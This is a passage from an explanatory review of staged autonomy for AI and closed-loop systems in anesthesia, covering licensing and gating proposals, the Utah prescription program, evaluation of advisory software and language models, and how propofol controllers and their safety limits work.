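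The comparison with a trainee assumes abilities that a controller may lack. Trainees who have managed a hundred routine anesthetics can also notice that the drip has come out, talk to the surgeon and call for help when something looks odd, and supervisors have watched them do the whole job. A controller's hundred good cases show only that it can adjust propofol under the conditions of those cases. Festor and colleagues would require software to recognize its own uncertainty, much as a trainee must know when to call for help, before it works without continuous oversight.

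A fault in a controller can also be present in every hospital that uses it, whereas a trainee's bad habit endangers only that trainee's patients. But engineers can test the same controller in thousands of simulated emergencies, more than any trainee could complete.

Closed-loop drug delivery also has a precedent in the artificial pancreas, which measures glucose and adjusts insulin. Rokach traces its progress over more than two decades from closely monitored feasibility studies to devices that the FDA has cleared for home use. Of the 184 studies of closed-loop or semi-autonomous systems in Rokach's collection, 125 concerned glucose and 10 concerned anesthesia or sedation. Gradual deployment worked for the artificial pancreas, but with a fallback that anesthesia lacks, because a person with diabetes is usually awake, can often feel their glucose falling, and can eat sugar.

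### Proposals for medical AI

Several researchers have turned this reasoning into general schemes for medical AI. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, argue that software's autonomy must depend on accumulated evidence. At the first level of their scheme, the software observes and raises alerts, and at the second it makes recommendations that humans review. Both are advisory use. At the third and highest level, it may act directly in clearly defined cases under continued supervision. The scheme explicitly excludes full autonomy.

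The scheme lists 16 measurements that could inform a decision to give a system more autonomy. These include the override rate (the share of outputs that a human reviewer changes), calibration error (the gap between the software's confidence and its accuracy) and the share of actions that stay within permitted limits. Acceptable values are left to later work, so two hospitals could both follow the scheme while one promoted a system at an override rate of 1 percent and the other at 20 percent. The scheme was also built for language models that handle records and messages, and a reviewer often has time to read their output before anyone acts on it.

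Other schemes include higher levels of autonomy. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) also has three levels, but at the third the software runs a whole workflow, from checking image quality to scheduling follow-up, and refers exceptions to a human. Festor and colleagues include a top level with no human backup, which in 2021 they called unrealistic for drug dosing and questioned whether it would ever be desirable.

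*The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a paper on AI that prescribes drugs, suggests that safety requirements may themselves limit autonomy. Software that declines uncertain cases, calls in a clinician when needed and exposes its reasoning for audit resembles closely supervised decision support. The same is true of a propofol controller that alerts a clinician whenever its uncertainty is high, because someone has to be close enough to respond.

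Bitterman and colleagues argued in 2020 that regulators should consider how autonomously developers intend medical AI to work. *Defining autonomy in medical AI* summarizes their proposal, which uses risk-based levels of autonomy to guide regulation and clinical evaluation. Regulators can use a system's intended level to decide how demanding to be, but that doesn't settle whether the system must first operate at a lower level of autonomy.

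#### Licensing software like a clinician

Licensing would settle that question, because it includes a period of supervised practice. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) propose licensing generative AI because its wide range of uses is a poor fit for rules written for devices with narrow tasks. As Penn LDI describes the scheme, the software would pass an examination and then complete a supervised "residency" at an accredited center. Its license would state which functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital would grant its own privileges within that license and could withdraw them, and a national board could suspend or revoke the license.

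Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026), in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, endorse tying autonomy to demonstrated safety for software that works without a clinician reviewing each case. In Bergman's example, an AI providing primary care in a rural clinic would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the American medical licensing examination, and then perform adequately on a set number of reviewed cases. Its license would cover a limited range of work and expire after a year or two unless renewed.

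Proponents disagree about how much an examination can show. Bressman (2026) writes in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that passing a board-style exam is no longer a meaningful benchmark, because a model can answer test questions well and still behave unpredictably in practice. For anesthesia, the examination matters less than the rest of the scheme. Ordinary device regulation suits a propofol controller better than a chatbot, because the controller has a single narrow task. The supervised period, hospital-specific privileges and the power to revoke them would all transfer easily to anesthesia.

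A license can also weaken gating if the people who want to restrict a system are the ones who must justify their position. Gating keeps a system at its current level of autonomy while doubts remain. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill, would create licenses with four autonomy settings and guarantee a decision within 90 days of a complete application. Any rule restricting what AI may do would need a two-thirds majority of the governing board, so a bare majority of members with doubts could not pass a stricter rule.

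#### A gated program in Utah

Utah began a gated program in January 2026 for a much simpler task than anesthesia, renewing existing prescriptions with software from the company Doctronic. The Utah Department of Commerce described the phases that April in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In Phase One, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In Phase Two, a clinician reviews each renewal soon after the software issues it, and in Phase Three, clinicians check only a random sample. The program must show consistent safety in each phase before the next begins. In Phase One, physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026).

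TechTarget reports that after five months, the software had recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician had agreed in 91 percent of those. In the other 9 percent, or about 6.5 percent of all requests, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Without prior review, those renewals would have gone ahead before anyone asked for that information, though some may well have been harmless.

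Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the program's suspension. The state refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every decision. Physician review addresses the worry about the current phase but gives no reason to think later phases will be safe. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that physicians were still reviewing every renewal and that Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. Bressman complains that under this approach companies define their own benchmarks and deploy first.

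Utah's second phase, in which physicians review renewals after they are issued, has no equivalent in anesthesia. If a physician finds a bad renewal that afternoon, the pharmacy may not have filled it, or the patient may have taken only one pill. If a propofol dose stops a patient's breathing, a review an hour later is too late to help. Anesthesia systems therefore have no comparably safe step between having a clinician who can intervene immediately and having none.

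### The cost of waiting

Every gate also delays patients' access to a system that may be better than present care. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel argue that the shortage of clinicians creates urgent demand for autonomous AI. Bergman puts the American shortfall at tens of thousands of physicians across medicine. He argues that tools that make existing clinicians more productive can't close it, because the number of clinicians still limits the amount of care, and that only software that works with little or no supervision adds capacity. His rural patients now wait weeks or drive for hours. In Britain, the National Engineering Policy Centre's *Towards autonomous systems in healthcare* (2023) suggests that carefully designed autonomous systems could shorten hospital stays, lower costs and reduce health inequalities.

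Current care also includes human dosing errors. British reviewers investigating cardiac arrests around surgery, for example, found doses that were poorly matched to patients. Comparing a new machine with a flawless anesthesiologist would ignore the harm these errors cause.

An invented example shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose that 100,000 people a year receive a certain kind of sedation, and 10 of them suffer serious harm. A new autonomous system has an 80 percent chance of reducing that number to 5 and a 20 percent chance of raising it to 50. If every hospital adopts the system now and a bad system takes a year to detect, the expected number harmed in that year is

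0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50 = 14.

That is worse than the present 10, even though the system is probably safer. A year of gated testing that settled the question would be worthwhile. But if the testing took three years, it would be expected to do more harm than having no gate. The delay would lead to an expected 0.8 × 5 × 3 = 12 patients being harmed who would otherwise have been spared, while the testing would protect an expected 0.2 × 40 = 8.

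Much of that cost disappears if the intermediate stage already helps patients. If a supervised machine doses better than people do, patients benefit while the anesthesiologist is still there, and gating postpones only the saving in staff. Human dosing errors are therefore a reason to adopt good supervised systems quickly, and give little reason to skip supervision. (The three-drug system that kept patients in target longer than clinicians did was supervised. Time in target is a surrogate endpoint, though, so the result does not establish that fewer patients came to harm.)

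The objection based on staffing shortages is harder to answer, because a supervised machine needs roughly as many anesthesiologists as before. But removing the safety requirement would add little capacity for general anesthesia, since a propofol controller can't place the breathing tube or treat a hemorrhage. Delay does the most harm in light sedation, where the alternative may be no procedure at all or a sedative from someone with little training. A regulator could reasonably compare a machine for light sedation with the care those patients actually get. However, the places with the fewest clinicians are also the least able to rescue a patient when the machine fails, so relaxing the requirement for them would expose their patients first to any remaining faults.

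### Approving the final use in one step

A developer could instead seek approval for autonomous delivery from the start. It would submit a single safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The regulator would then approve or refuse that use.

Developing a system for full autonomy from the start has advantages. The developer has to plan for loose electrodes, injected ketamine and everything else an anesthesiologist would have handled, whereas the developer of a supervised product can leave those problems to the person in the room. The evidence also comes from testing the system as patients will experience it. And there is no partly proven product already on sale to create commercial pressure for a further increase in autonomy.

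*Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, defines autonomous medical AI as software that makes clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creator accepts medical liability. One such system reads photographs to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. Researchers can test a system like this in its final form without endangering anyone, by comparing its answers with those of experts before anyone acts on them. They can't test a propofol controller this way, because each dose changes the patient's next BIS reading. If the controller runs silently while a clinician gives the drug, the readings reflect the clinician's doses, and researchers can't see how the patient would have responded to the controller's.

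The first patients to receive drugs from an autonomous controller would therefore need a clinician nearby, even if the developer wanted approval only for use without one. Rokach describes a registered randomized trial in which a reinforcement-learning system doses the sedative ciprofol during surgical abortion, with no anesthesiologist involved in dosing decisions. Removing the anesthesiologist from those decisions is still a smaller step than leaving the patient with nobody ready to intervene.

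A single safety case would also contain supervised trials, so in practice it differs from gating in what hospitals may use in the meantime. Under gating, they can adopt the supervised version once it has passed its own test, which brings earlier benefits and data from many more patients. Under a single safety case, supervised use stays inside trials, where patients consent to the experiment and researchers can hold the software fixed. In their own work on a safety case, Festor and colleagues leave room for a compromise by varying the evidence and argument with the system's intended autonomy and the clinic's readiness for it. A regulator could require a complete case for each stage and treat results from the previous stage as only part of the evidence.

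## Advisory use: what agreement with anesthesiologists can show

An advisory system gives no drugs, so it can help or harm patients only once clinicians see its advice. Researchers can therefore start testing it without affecting any patient. In replay, they feed it records of finished operations and compare its recommendations with what the anesthesiologists did. In silent running, it reads the monitors during a live operation, but the clinicians can't see its output.

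Replay is cheap and can cover thousands of operations, so it is good for finding software that recommends absurd doses. Silent running also exposes practical problems, such as a monitor that loses its connection or a reading that arrives a minute late. It also lets researchers ask the anesthesiologist afterwards why she raised the propofol, which a record rarely explains.

But in both kinds of test, the patient receives only the clinician's doses. If the software recommends cutting our 70-kilogram patient's propofol target from 3.0 to 2.0 and the anesthesiologist keeps it at 3.0, nobody learns whether the lower target would have brought the BIS to 50 or woken the patient.

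### A replay study in six Chinese hospitals

Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evaluation of an AI-Assisted Decision Support System for General Anesthesia Management*, replayed the records of 1,008 adults through a system called ZW-AA-001. The patients had planned, noncardiac surgery under fully intravenous anesthesia at six centers in China in 2024. The system combines fixed rules with a neural network that uses age, weight and vital signs. It targets a BIS of 40 to 60 and also recommends drugs to correct blood pressure and heart rate. One author is the legal representative of the company that holds the patent.

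The researchers counted a match when the software and the anesthesiologist both adjusted the same drug within a five-minute window centered on the action of one of them. If the anesthesiologists made A adjustments, the software made S, and M of these matched, then

agreement = M / (A + S − M).

The denominator counts each matched pair once, plus each action that only one side took. For all drugs together, this gives 6,060 / (6,694 + 7,630 − 6,060), or 73.3 percent.

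| Drug | Anesthesiologists | Software | Matched | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 5,996 | 5,463 | 5,463 | 91.1% |
| Urapidil (lowers blood pressure) | 460 | 1,509 | 452 | 29.8% |
| Ephedrine (raises blood pressure) | 132 | 481 | 91 | 17.4% |
| Atropine (speeds up the heart) | 99 | 172 | 49 | 22.1% |
| Esmolol (slows the heart) | 7 | 5 | 5 | 71.4% |
| All | 6,694 | 7,630 | 6,060 | 73.3% |

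Propofol accounts for nine tenths of the matches, and without it agreement falls to 26.3 percent.

Even the 91.1 percent figure for propofol greatly overstates agreement, because the study counted a match whenever the system and the anesthesiologist both changed the infusion rate, even in opposite directions. They changed it in the same direction in 3,746 of the 5,463 matches, or 68.6 percent. In the other 1,717, one raised the rate while the other lowered it. If these count as disagreements, the same formula gives 48.6 percent agreement for propofol, and overall agreement falls from 73.3 to 43.5 percent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a clinician who blindly followed such advice could oversedate a patient or let one become aware during surgery.

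### How many matches chance would produce

Two people who adjust the same drug often enough will sometimes do so within minutes of each other, even if neither has any idea what the other is doing. The anesthesiologists changed the propofol about six times per patient, and the median operation lasted 74 minutes. A five-minute window would therefore contain 0.4 of their adjustments on average. If these were scattered at random, the chance that a window contained at least one would be

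1 − e^(−0.4) = 0.33.

By this estimate, about 1,800 of the software's 5,463 propofol adjustments would match by chance. The estimate is rough because operations vary in length and clinicians bunch their adjustments together.

The window may also have been wider than described. For urapidil, the typical gap between the software's recommendation and the anesthesiologist's matching dose was 162.5 seconds, but a centered five-minute window allows gaps of at most 150 seconds. If gaps of up to five minutes either way counted as matches, chance would produce about 3,000 propofol matches.

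Chance also produces some agreement on direction. The software and the anesthesiologists each raised the propofol in about half of their adjustments, so random choices would agree in about 2,730 of the 5,463 matches. The actual number was 3,746, which is clearly better than chance but only 37 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The study does report statistics meant to correct for chance. One of them, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, is twice the proportion of agreement minus one, so 91.1 percent becomes 0.822. This only puts the original percentage on a different scale, so the correction is the same however wide the window is and however often people adjust the drug.

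Chance can't explain why every propofol adjustment by the software matched one by an anesthesiologist. The software assessed the patient continuously, regardless of what the clinicians did. It recommended urapidil 1,057 times when no anesthesiologist gave it, yet in 1,008 operations it never adjusted propofol unless an anesthesiologist did too. Chen and colleagues don't explain this, but perhaps their procedure kept only the software's propofol adjustments that fell near a clinician's.

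Or perhaps the software had learned from some of the same cases. The paper's methods section describes separate training and validation datasets, but its discussion describes developing the system with a database of over 1,000 patients and 6,000 interventions, about the size of the test set. With either explanation, 91.1 percent would be a poor guide to how the software would do with new patients.

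### Why agreement is not safety

Measuring agreement assumes that the anesthesiologist's decision is right. If the anesthesiologist has overlooked our patient's BIS of 32, software gets credit for leaving the propofol unchanged but not for reducing it. Chen and colleagues chose not to have experts review the disagreements, so nobody knows whether the software or the anesthesiologist was right in the 1,717 disagreements over propofol.

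They suggest that the software may have lost points on blood pressure because it followed guidelines more strictly than the clinicians did. Its stated rules only partly support this. The guidelines they cite recommend keeping mean arterial pressure above 65. A patient at 85/50 has a mean pressure of about 62, but the software's rules would not call for ephedrine until mean pressure fell below 60. For high pressure, the rules call for urapidil whenever systolic pressure exceeds 130 and diastolic pressure is at least 60, even if the patient's usual pressure is higher than that. An anesthesiologist who knows the patient might reasonably leave that pressure untreated.

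In *Artificial intelligence and EEG during anesthesia*, Introna, Karippacheril and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of medical AI studies in general. They argue that comparing an algorithm with human judgment while ignoring the patient's context does not reflect how clinicians work.

Replay also distorts the count of disagreements. When the software recommended urapidil that the recorded patient never received, the patient's blood pressure may have stayed high and triggered the same recommendation again. Some of the 1,057 unmatched doses may therefore be repeats that a single real dose would have prevented. A real dose could equally have lowered the pressure too far.

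The software's apparent speed is similarly hard to interpret. Its propofol recommendations typically came 77.5 seconds before the anesthesiologist's adjustment, which Chen and colleagues present as shorter decision-making time. But propofol acts with a delay, so an anesthesiologist who sees the BIS rise may sensibly wait for the last increase to take effect, and the records don't distinguish this from slow decision-making.

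The agreement formula leaves out quiet periods, when neither the software nor the anesthesiologist did anything. Including them would probably raise the agreement rate, as Chen and colleagues point out, but would make it almost meaningless. The 1,008 operations lasted roughly 75,000 minutes and included 6,694 interventions, so software that never recommended anything would agree with the anesthesiologists in more than 90 percent of minutes. The important questions about a quiet period are whether the software would have disturbed a stable patient and whether both sides missed a problem.

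An average can also hide rare but dangerous recommendations. If the software had recommended tripling the propofol in one bleeding patient, the agreement rate would still have been 73.3 percent.

### Trials in which clinicians saw the advice

Showing the advice to clinicians overcomes the main limitation of replay, because the patient's response now reflects any advice the clinician followed. It also means that researchers are testing the software and the clinician together.

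#### A propofol adviser

Vellinga, Introna and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of a Bayesian based advisory tool for target-controlled infusion of propofol*, tested software that suggests a new target for the pump. They aimed to keep qCON, another index computed from the brain's electrical activity, between 35 and 55. According to the entry in the Dutch trial register Onderzoek met mensen, the tool uses measurements to keep updating the curve that relates propofol concentration to its effect.

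The tutorial *Bayesian statistics in anesthesia practice* explains how a model starts with a prediction for the average patient of a given age and sex, then uses each measurement to adjust it to the individual patient. As a simplified example, suppose the average patient needs a propofol concentration of 3.0, but this patient's first reading points to 2.0. If both numbers are equally uncertain, the new estimate is 2.5. A second, independent reading that also points to 2.0 moves the estimate to (3.0 + 2.0 + 2.0) / 3, or about 2.3. A single odd reading therefore has a limited effect, but the estimate still adjusts to a patient who needs less than average.

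Vellinga and colleagues randomized 100 patients. Clinicians could see the advice in one group, while in the other the researchers hid the screen, which is close to silent running. Clinicians in both groups could change the pump's target at any time. The index stayed in range for 90 percent of the time with the advice and 84 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). They attribute the result mostly to the control group's good performance, which left little room for improvement, and suggest that the tool might help novices learn to adjust propofol.

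The trial did not test whether the advice helps novices, though a benefit is plausible. It also measured only a surrogate endpoint, and clinicians had the advice for only 50 patients, far too few to reveal a rare harm. It is still better evidence of the advice's value than the replay of 1,008 patients, because it compares patients whose clinicians had the advice with those whose clinicians did not.

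#### An automatic controller turned adviser

Assisted fluid management, software from Edwards Lifesciences, recommends when to give a bolus, a quick dose of intravenous fluid. It predicts how much the bolus would increase stroke volume, the amount of blood the heart pumps with each beat. The clinician sets a threshold of 10, 15 or 20 percent, and the software recommends a bolus when the predicted increase exceeds it. It learns from the patient's response to earlier boluses.

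The underlying algorithm began as a closed loop that gave fluid automatically. Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues confirm in *Computer-assisted Individualized Hemodynamic Management Reduces Intraoperative Hypotension in Intermediate- and High-risk Surgery* (2021) that the adviser has the same core as the closed-loop system in their earlier studies. Sironis, a company partly owned by two of the researchers, developed that system and licensed it to Edwards. In an August 2024 letter, the FDA classed the product as an "Adjunctive Open Loop Fluid Therapy Recommender," where "open loop" means that the advice takes effect only if a clinician acts on it.

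This algorithm delivered treatment automatically in research before it was marketed as an advisory system, whereas gating would put the advisory stage first. Joosten and colleagues note that a clinician who accepted every prompt would give the same treatment as the closed loop, apart from short delays. The two stages therefore differ only when clinicians refuse prompts or are slow to accept them.

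In an Edwards-funded study of 330 patients at nine American hospitals, clinicians declined 1,209 of 2,550 prompts from fluid management software, or 47 percent (Maheshwari, Malhotra and Bao, 2021, *Assisted Fluid Management Software Guidance for Intraoperative Fluid Administration*). By far the most common reason was that the patient's blood pressure was normal, which accounted for 598 of the 1,451 reasons given. Clinicians cited suspected bad data only 52 times and being busy only 54 times.

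A normal blood pressure doesn't show whether the advice or the clinicians were right. Patients can lose up to 20 percent of their blood volume before the pressure falls, according to Maheshwari and colleagues. But a patient whose stroke volume would rise with more fluid may be fine without it. The same researchers say there is only weak evidence that this kind of fluid management improves outcomes.

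Stroke volume rose by the desired amount after 66 percent of the boluses the software recommended, compared with 41 percent of those clinicians gave on their own initiative. This comparison is biased toward the software for two reasons. First, clinicians had screened out the recommendations they disliked, so the 66 percent partly reflects their judgment. Second, the software recommends a bolus whenever it predicts a good response, so clinicians probably gave many of their own boluses when it predicted a poor one. Some of those patients may have been bleeding and needed fluid just to keep their stroke volume from falling.

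The study had no control group, so it can't show whether patients did better with the software. An independent committee judged nine serious adverse events in six patients to be possibly related to the software and none to be definitely related. Four of the nine were kidney injuries.

Joosten and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 38 patients at one French hospital. Patients with computer assistance spent 1.2 percent of the operation with low blood pressure, compared with 21.5 percent for patients whose clinicians adjusted everything by hand. Minor complications did not differ significantly (42 against 58 percent). But the computer-assisted group received both fluid advice and a closed loop that delivered norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. The lead investigator also had to be present to supervise the computer systems. The trial therefore doesn't show how much the advice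 contributed by itself.

#### Warnings of low blood pressure

Some software predicts a fall in blood pressure and leaves the treatment to the clinician. Its warnings are particularly hard to evaluate because treatment can prevent the fall they predict. If the clinician treats the patient and the pressure holds, the warning looks like a false alarm in the record. It looks accurate if the clinician ignores it and the pressure drops, even though the patient is worse off.

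A trial of these warnings therefore has to record what clinicians did after each one, as Maheshwari and colleagues did for fluid prompts. Otherwise, if the trial showed no benefit, readers could not tell whether the warnings were poor or the clinicians had ignored them. The predictions are also in dispute. Introna and colleagues report concerns about possible bias in a machine-learning index that predicts low blood pressure during surgery.

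### General-purpose models as advisers

ZW-AA-001 and the fluid software each cover a few drugs, whereas a large language model can comment on almost anything in the operating room, including the diagnosis. *AnesTRACE* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models on real surgical records. In 493 single decisions, the model received a written summary of the patient's state and proposed what to do. In 167 longer episodes, it made a series of decisions, requested information and saw what happened next in the record.

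Anesthesiologists set criteria for each case that allowed more than one acceptable plan, which avoids the worst problem with agreement rates. A smaller AI model, trained on judgments that anesthesiologists had reviewed, then scored the answers. The table gives the share of outputs with a major or critical safety error, which could be an unsafe action, a harmful omission or an inappropriate delay. The last column gives the 95th-percentile response time for answers in longer episodes.

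| Model | Quality, single decisions | Serious errors | Quality, longer episodes | Serious errors | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.2 | 3.4% | 82.7 | 17.5% | 74.3 s |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.8 | 9.4% | 79.4 | 24.3% | 69.2 s |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.6 | 14.8% | 80.0 | 19.2% | 14.4 s |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 75.2 | 13.5% | 66.1 | 38.5% | 101.4 s |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.1 | 27.7% | 55.1 | 61.9% | 27.2 s |

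GPT-6 Astra, the best model overall, made a serious error in about one in six decisions in longer episodes. It was also too slow to meet the 30-second limit suggested by a collaborating anesthesiologist. DeepSeek-V4-Pro met the limit and performed nearly as well. Among models small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, Huang and colleagues consider Qwen3.5-9B the most practical starting point, though still far from ready for patient care.

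The models' performance depends partly on getting the right information. When Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model, could not request clinical details, its serious error rate in longer episodes rose from 32.5 to 54.3 percent. Models also did worse when they had to read vital signs from graphs than when they received the same information as text. An anesthesiologist who types a short question into a chatbot during an operation may therefore get worse advice than the models gave in these tests.

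The error rate was much higher in longer episodes (17.5 percent) than in single decisions (3.4 percent), but the two rates are not strictly comparable. For single decisions, the researchers assessed the safety of both interventions and plans for reassessment, while in the longer episodes they assessed only interventions. The AI grader's safety ratings also correlated much more strongly with the anesthesiologists' in the longer episodes (0.80) than in the single decisions (0.51), so the 17.5 percent figure deserves more confidence. Both rates come from cases that overlap with the grader's training data, so its accuracy on unfamiliar cases is unknown.

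AnesTRACE is still a replay. If a model recommends a dangerous dose, the next patient state it receives reflects the human anesthesiologist's treatment, not the recommended dose. These tests therefore can't show whether one bad recommendation would lead to a worse one.

### Whether advice is a low-risk stage

Advice helps or harms a patient only if a clinician follows it, so it matters whether clinicians can tell good advice from bad. The overall acceptance rate doesn't measure this. Suppose that 5 of every 100 recommendations are dangerous. A clinician who accepts 53 percent of them at random, which is about the acceptance rate in the fluid study, will follow two or three dangerous recommendations and reject about 45 good ones. A second clinician who accepts 90 of the 95 good recommendations and only one of the dangerous ones keeps her patients safer, even though she accepts 91 percent of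 the advice.

Neither the replay study nor the fluid study measured this ability. If the anesthesiologists in the Chinese hospitals had seen the software's recommendations, they would have received propofol advice that contradicted their own decisions about 1.7 times per operation, and advice to give urapidil when they otherwise would not have about once per operation. Some would have caught their own mistakes, but others might have deferred to the software while busy with a difficult airway. Relying on advice for a long time could also erode their vigilance and skill.

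Advice is still safer than automatic delivery when the software is the same and the clinician is attentive. A wrong suggestion takes effect only if the clinician accepts it, and the clinician can then see the blood pressure fall and reverse the change before making another. This protection weakens as clinicians come to accept suggestions without checking them. It is also weaker for broad advice from a language model than for a suggested propofol target, because a confident but wrong diagnosis takes longer to check than a number on a pump.

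Before the advice reaches any patient, researchers could measure how well anesthesiologists protect against errors in it. They could insert wrong recommendations into simulated operations, at both busy and quiet moments, and count how many the anesthesiologists follow.

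## Supervised closed-loop delivery: how it works and what trials have found

A closed loop shows how the patient responds to the software's own doses, which replay and silent running cannot do. But a bad dose also takes effect before anyone has approved it, so designers add limits, signal checks and a way for the anesthesiologist to take over.

### How a controller computes the dose

A propofol controller repeats one short cycle throughout the operation:

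1. It reads the latest value from the brain monitor.
2. It filters the reading to smooth out rapid jitter, which is mostly noise.
3. It subtracts the target from the filtered reading to get the error.
4. It computes a new infusion rate from the error.
5. It trims that rate to fit the safety limits.
6. It sends the rate to the pump and waits for the next reading.

Van Heusden, Dumont and colleagues (2014) ran this cycle every 5 seconds in children having endoscopies, as reported in *Design and clinical evaluation of robust PID control of propofol anesthesia*. Filtering and the monitor itself both add delay. They cite tests in which the BIS monitor took 14 to 66 seconds to register a change in the patient. They used a different brain index, the WAVCNS, which also runs from 0 to 100. Its monitor responds in a fixed, known way.

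The best-known formula for the new rate is proportional-integral-derivative control, or PID, which is also common in industry:

rate = K<sub>P</sub> × e + K<sub>I</sub> × S + K<sub>D</sub> × r

Here e is the error, S is the running total of past errors (each multiplied by the time it lasted), and r is how fast the BIS is rising, in points per minute. The gains K<sub>P</sub>, K<sub>I</sub> and K<sub>D</sub> are constants that set how strongly each term affects the dose.

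The proportional term, K<sub>P</sub> × e, depends on the present error, so a BIS far above the target produces a high propofol infusion rate. This term alone would stop the pump as soon as the BIS reached the target, and the patient would begin to wake. The integral term, K<sub>I</sub> × S, prevents this by growing while the BIS is too high and shrinking while it is too low, until it settles at the infusion rate that holds this patient at the target.

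The derivative term, K<sub>D</sub> × r, adds drug when the BIS is climbing, before the error becomes large. It also magnifies noise, so *Controlling Level of Unconsciousness by Titrating Propofol with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) measures the change over 30 seconds. The paper uses its PID controller as a benchmark for one trained by reinforcement learning.

Suppose the anesthesiologist switches on a PID controller with a target BIS of 50 while our 70-kilogram patient has a BIS of 32 and the pump is delivering 6 milligrams a minute. For this weight, the first gains that van Heusden and colleagues tried are about 0.6 milligrams a minute for each point of error, 0.16 for each point of error that lasts a minute, and 0.33 for each point per minute that the BIS rises. They chose those gains for children and the WAVCNS, so this example shows the arithmetic and is not a guide to dosing an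 adult. The controller starts the integral term at the pump's current rate.

| Moment | BIS | Proportional | Integral | Derivative | Computed rate | Pump delivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-on | 32, steady | −10.8 | 6.0 | 0 | −4.8 | 0 |
| Three and a half minutes later | 46, rising 4 points a minute | −2.4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| One minute after the surgeon cuts | 65, up from 50 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 19.0 | 19.0 |

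When the system is switched on, the formula gives a negative rate. The pump can't take drug out of the patient, so it stops and the propofol starts to wear off. If the BIS then rises by 4 points a minute, the pump restarts at a BIS of about 38 and is delivering 2.2 milligrams a minute when the BIS reaches 46.

Eventually the BIS settles at 50, where the proportional and derivative terms are zero. The integral term alone supplies about 3.8 milligrams a minute, enough to hold the concentration of 2.0 that this patient needs. When the surgeon cuts, all three terms raise the infusion rate.

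If the running total kept accumulating while the pump was stopped, each minute at a BIS of 32 would take another 2.9 milligrams a minute off the rate. After five minutes, the integral term would have fallen from 6 to −8.4, and the pump would still be off when the BIS got back to 50, with the patient on the way to waking up. Engineers call this windup. Van Heusden and colleagues prevent it by freezing the running total whenever the pump is at a limit, as the example does. The controller in *Constrained Control of Depth of Hypnosis During Induction Phase* (2018) continuously resets the total instead.

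Choosing the gains is difficult because patients differ so much. Gains that suit an average patient can make the dose swing in someone who responds strongly. Van Heusden and colleagues modeled 14 children individually and set the gains cautiously. Even in the least favorable model, the loop would have stayed stable until the patient's response was four times as strong as modeled.

In the first 23 children, the index still overshot the target by an average of 10 points during induction, and by 20 at worst. The overshoot was larger than the simulations had predicted, and the researchers retuned the controller. The system eventually controlled anesthesia in 102 of the 108 children in the study, most of whom kept breathing on their own.

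### Controllers that model the patient

A PID controller does not model how propofol acts in the body. Billard warns that it may oscillate around the target, react late to sudden changes and behave erratically when artifacts interrupt the signal, and thinks a model-based controller is probably safer.

The system in the Japanese three-drug trial, Nihon Kohden's AsisTIVA, is model-based. As the patient loses consciousness, its software repeatedly records the BIS along with the propofol concentration that a drug model calculates for the same moment. It fits an S-shaped curve to these pairs and finds the concentration at which this patient's BIS should be 45. The pump then delivers propofol to reach that concentration, much as in target-controlled infusion. With a target BIS of 50, such a curve would put our patient's concentration near 2.0, and the controller could aim for it directly, whereas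 the PID controller would arrive at the same dose by accumulating errors.

In *The accuracy and clinical feasibility of a new Bayesian-based closed-loop control system*, De Smet, Struys and colleagues also adapt a model to the individual, using the same kind of Bayesian updating as the propofol adviser. Model predictive control is more elaborate. As Khodaei and colleagues describe it, the controller calculates the sequence of future doses with the best predicted result within stated limits, delivers only the first dose, then repeats the calculation with the next measurement.

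A model accounts for propofol that has not yet reached the brain, and it gives the controller something to base doses on when the signal drops out. But errors in the model cause dosing errors. For example, electrical interference during induction could distort the curve, and the patient would receive the wrong dose until enough good readings had corrected the curve.

Every propofol controller also has to account for the opioid, which reduces the need for propofol. Schiavo, Paltenghi and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical Performance of a Bispectral Index Controlled Closed-Loop Administration System*, evaluated ACTIVA, an Italian PID system that gives the opioid remifentanil in a fixed ratio to propofol, which the anesthesiologist can change. AsisTIVA instead estimates the amount of remifentanil beyond which more would barely reduce the patient's need for propofol, and gives about that much.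 This lets it dose an opioid without a pain monitor.

### The safety layer

A dosing formula alone does not prevent a dangerous dose, so controllers need separate rules that can override it. *Safety, constraints and anti-windup in closed-loop anesthesia*, by van Heusden, West and colleagues, proposes keeping the calculated propofol concentration in the brain between 1.5 and 8 micrograms per milliliter for patients who also receive remifentanil. The lower limit guards against awareness, since patients tend to wake at about 1.6, and the upper limit guards mainly against propofol's effects on the circulation.

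Two of the 45 adults reached a concentration limit. One was hard to put to sleep and roused again when the team inserted an airway device, and the controller raised the concentration to 8. The other cleared propofol unusually slowly. The calculated concentration fell to the lower limit of 1.5, but the brain index stayed below 40, so the limit was making the pump give this patient too much. The team reduced the lower limit to 1.

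AsisTIVA also has a lower limit of 1.4 for patients under 80 and 1.0 for older patients. One patient in its trial spent long periods with a BIS below 35 while the pump kept delivering propofol at that limit. Van Heusden and colleagues treat reaching a limit as the point when the anesthesiologist makes a clinical decision.

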